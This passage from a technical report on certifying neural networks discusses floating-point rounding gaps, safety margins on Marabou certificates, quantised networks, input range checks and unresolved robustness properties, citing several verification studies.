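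**Error margins.** Murray's own certifier requires the winning score to lead by an extra amount $E_{i,j}$, which bounds the effect of rounding at every allowed input:

$$f_i(x) - f_j(x) > \epsilon L_{i,j} + E_{i,j}.$$

The certifier rejected every guarantee that Murray's counterexamples had refuted. Its extra margin reduces the number of certified images slightly on the first two networks but by more than half on CIFAR-10. Tightening the margin with measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network recovers about half of that loss. In 16-bit arithmetic, the certifier could not certify anything. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

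A developer can add a margin to a Marabou certificate by proving a stronger property. In the worked example, if the deployed output always stays within 0.01 of the exact one, the developer proves that $y$ stays below 0.24. The bound at the root becomes $y \ge 0.24$, the same multipliers give −0.24 at both leaves, and the certificate remains valid.

Justifying the 0.01 for every input is the hard part. Valot and colleagues measured the difference between the trained and deployed versions of the helicopter weight estimator, whose accuracy requirements allowed a difference of 0.008. Over 4,288 test samples, the largest difference was 0.0000007 on an embedded processor with 32-bit numbers. In a simulation, it was 0.003 with 16-bit floating-point numbers and 0.02 with 12-bit integers, which was too much. These measurements suggest a small margin is enough, but they cover only samples. The team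 left a proof of the limit to future work.

A software verifier can analyse the C program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 small programs, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered correctly for 11% of the programs, answered wrongly for 3%, and gave no answer for the rest. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, but one tool, PeSCo, reported ten unsafe programs as safe. Manino and colleagues conclude that the tools cannot reliably check more than one layer at a time.

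A neural network verifier could also use the same arithmetic as the deployed network. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision and rounding and adds numbers in the same order. This requires a computer that always adds in one known order. ONNX files do not record the order, and graphics processors may vary it. Generated C code that is compiled without optimisation and runs on a single flight processor is much easier to match.

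A quantised network stores its weights and intermediate values as small integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided no sum exceeds the available range, which removes the uncertainty caused by summation order. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that verifying linear properties remains in NP, as it is with real numbers. Integer networks still round when they rescale a value between layers. A certificate could represent each rounding step with an extra variable between −0.5 and 0.5 (in units of the last digit), and the Farkas arithmetic would work as before. The existing checkers for Marabou's certificates have not been tested on networks encoded this way.

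Qualifying α,β-CROWN would not close the rounding gap, because even a perfect implementation of its method would analyse the network in real-number arithmetic. Qualification would help only with a verifier that analyses the arithmetic the deployed network uses.

### Do the inputs stay inside the region?

The original network satisfies its property for $x$ between 0 and 1. But if a faulty sensor delivers 1.3, the hidden unit returns 1.6 and the output is 0.3, above the limit of 0.25. The network and the certificate are both correct, but the proof does not cover this input.

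For a network with a few numerical inputs, a short program can check each value before the network runs. If the proof covers values up to 1, the program might reject a reading of 1.3 and switch to a backup, or replace it with 1. Replacing it brings the input back inside the proved region, but the developer must then show that treating 1.3 as 1 is safe for the system. Evidence about the sensor's range and failure modes helps show how often readings would fall outside that region.

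A region can also be too wide. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a yes/no input that the property file represents as any number from 0 to 1, because listing separate values makes verification slower. The proof then covers meaningless inputs such as 0.97. This does no harm if the proof succeeds, but the verifier may report a violation that could never occur.

Camera images are much harder, because robustness proofs cover only small changes to known photographs, and a new photograph will almost never be that close to a known one. Cordeiro and colleagues also cite a study in which accuracy varied by 6% between devices when the measurements included camera noise and image processing, which happen before the network receives its input. The developer of a network that uses camera images therefore needs representative test data and trials with the real camera.

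A qualified verifier would have proved the property over the same region, so qualification makes no difference here.

### What about properties without a certificate?

A set of valid certificates does not show how many other properties the developer tried to prove. For example, PANDA confirmed every robustness claim in its tests, but Zhong and colleagues selected only cases that CROWN had already proved. An assessor should therefore ask for the full list of properties, fixed before verification starts, and the verdict for each.

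A missing certificate can mean that the property is false or that the verifier could not decide. In Murray's tests on CIFAR-10, the exact certifier proved robustness for 46.1% of the images, and attacks showed that at least 33.4% were not robust. The remaining 20.5% were unresolved.

The developer can divide an unresolved region into smaller parts and try again. If 97 of 100 parts receive certificates, the developer can concentrate tests on the other three, retrain the network, or prevent the system from using the network there. Tests may justify using the network in those three parts, but they don't give the developer a proof for the whole region.

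This is the one gap that qualifying the verifier could narrow, because a qualified verifier could use methods that do not yet produce checkable proofs. In a comparison on 30 properties of digit-recognition networks, *TorchLean* proved six with its own checked methods, while an outside version of CROWN reported 13 as true. A developer who accepted only checked results would have needed other evidence for the seven properties that only CROWN reported as true. Qualification would still have left 17 properties without a proof.
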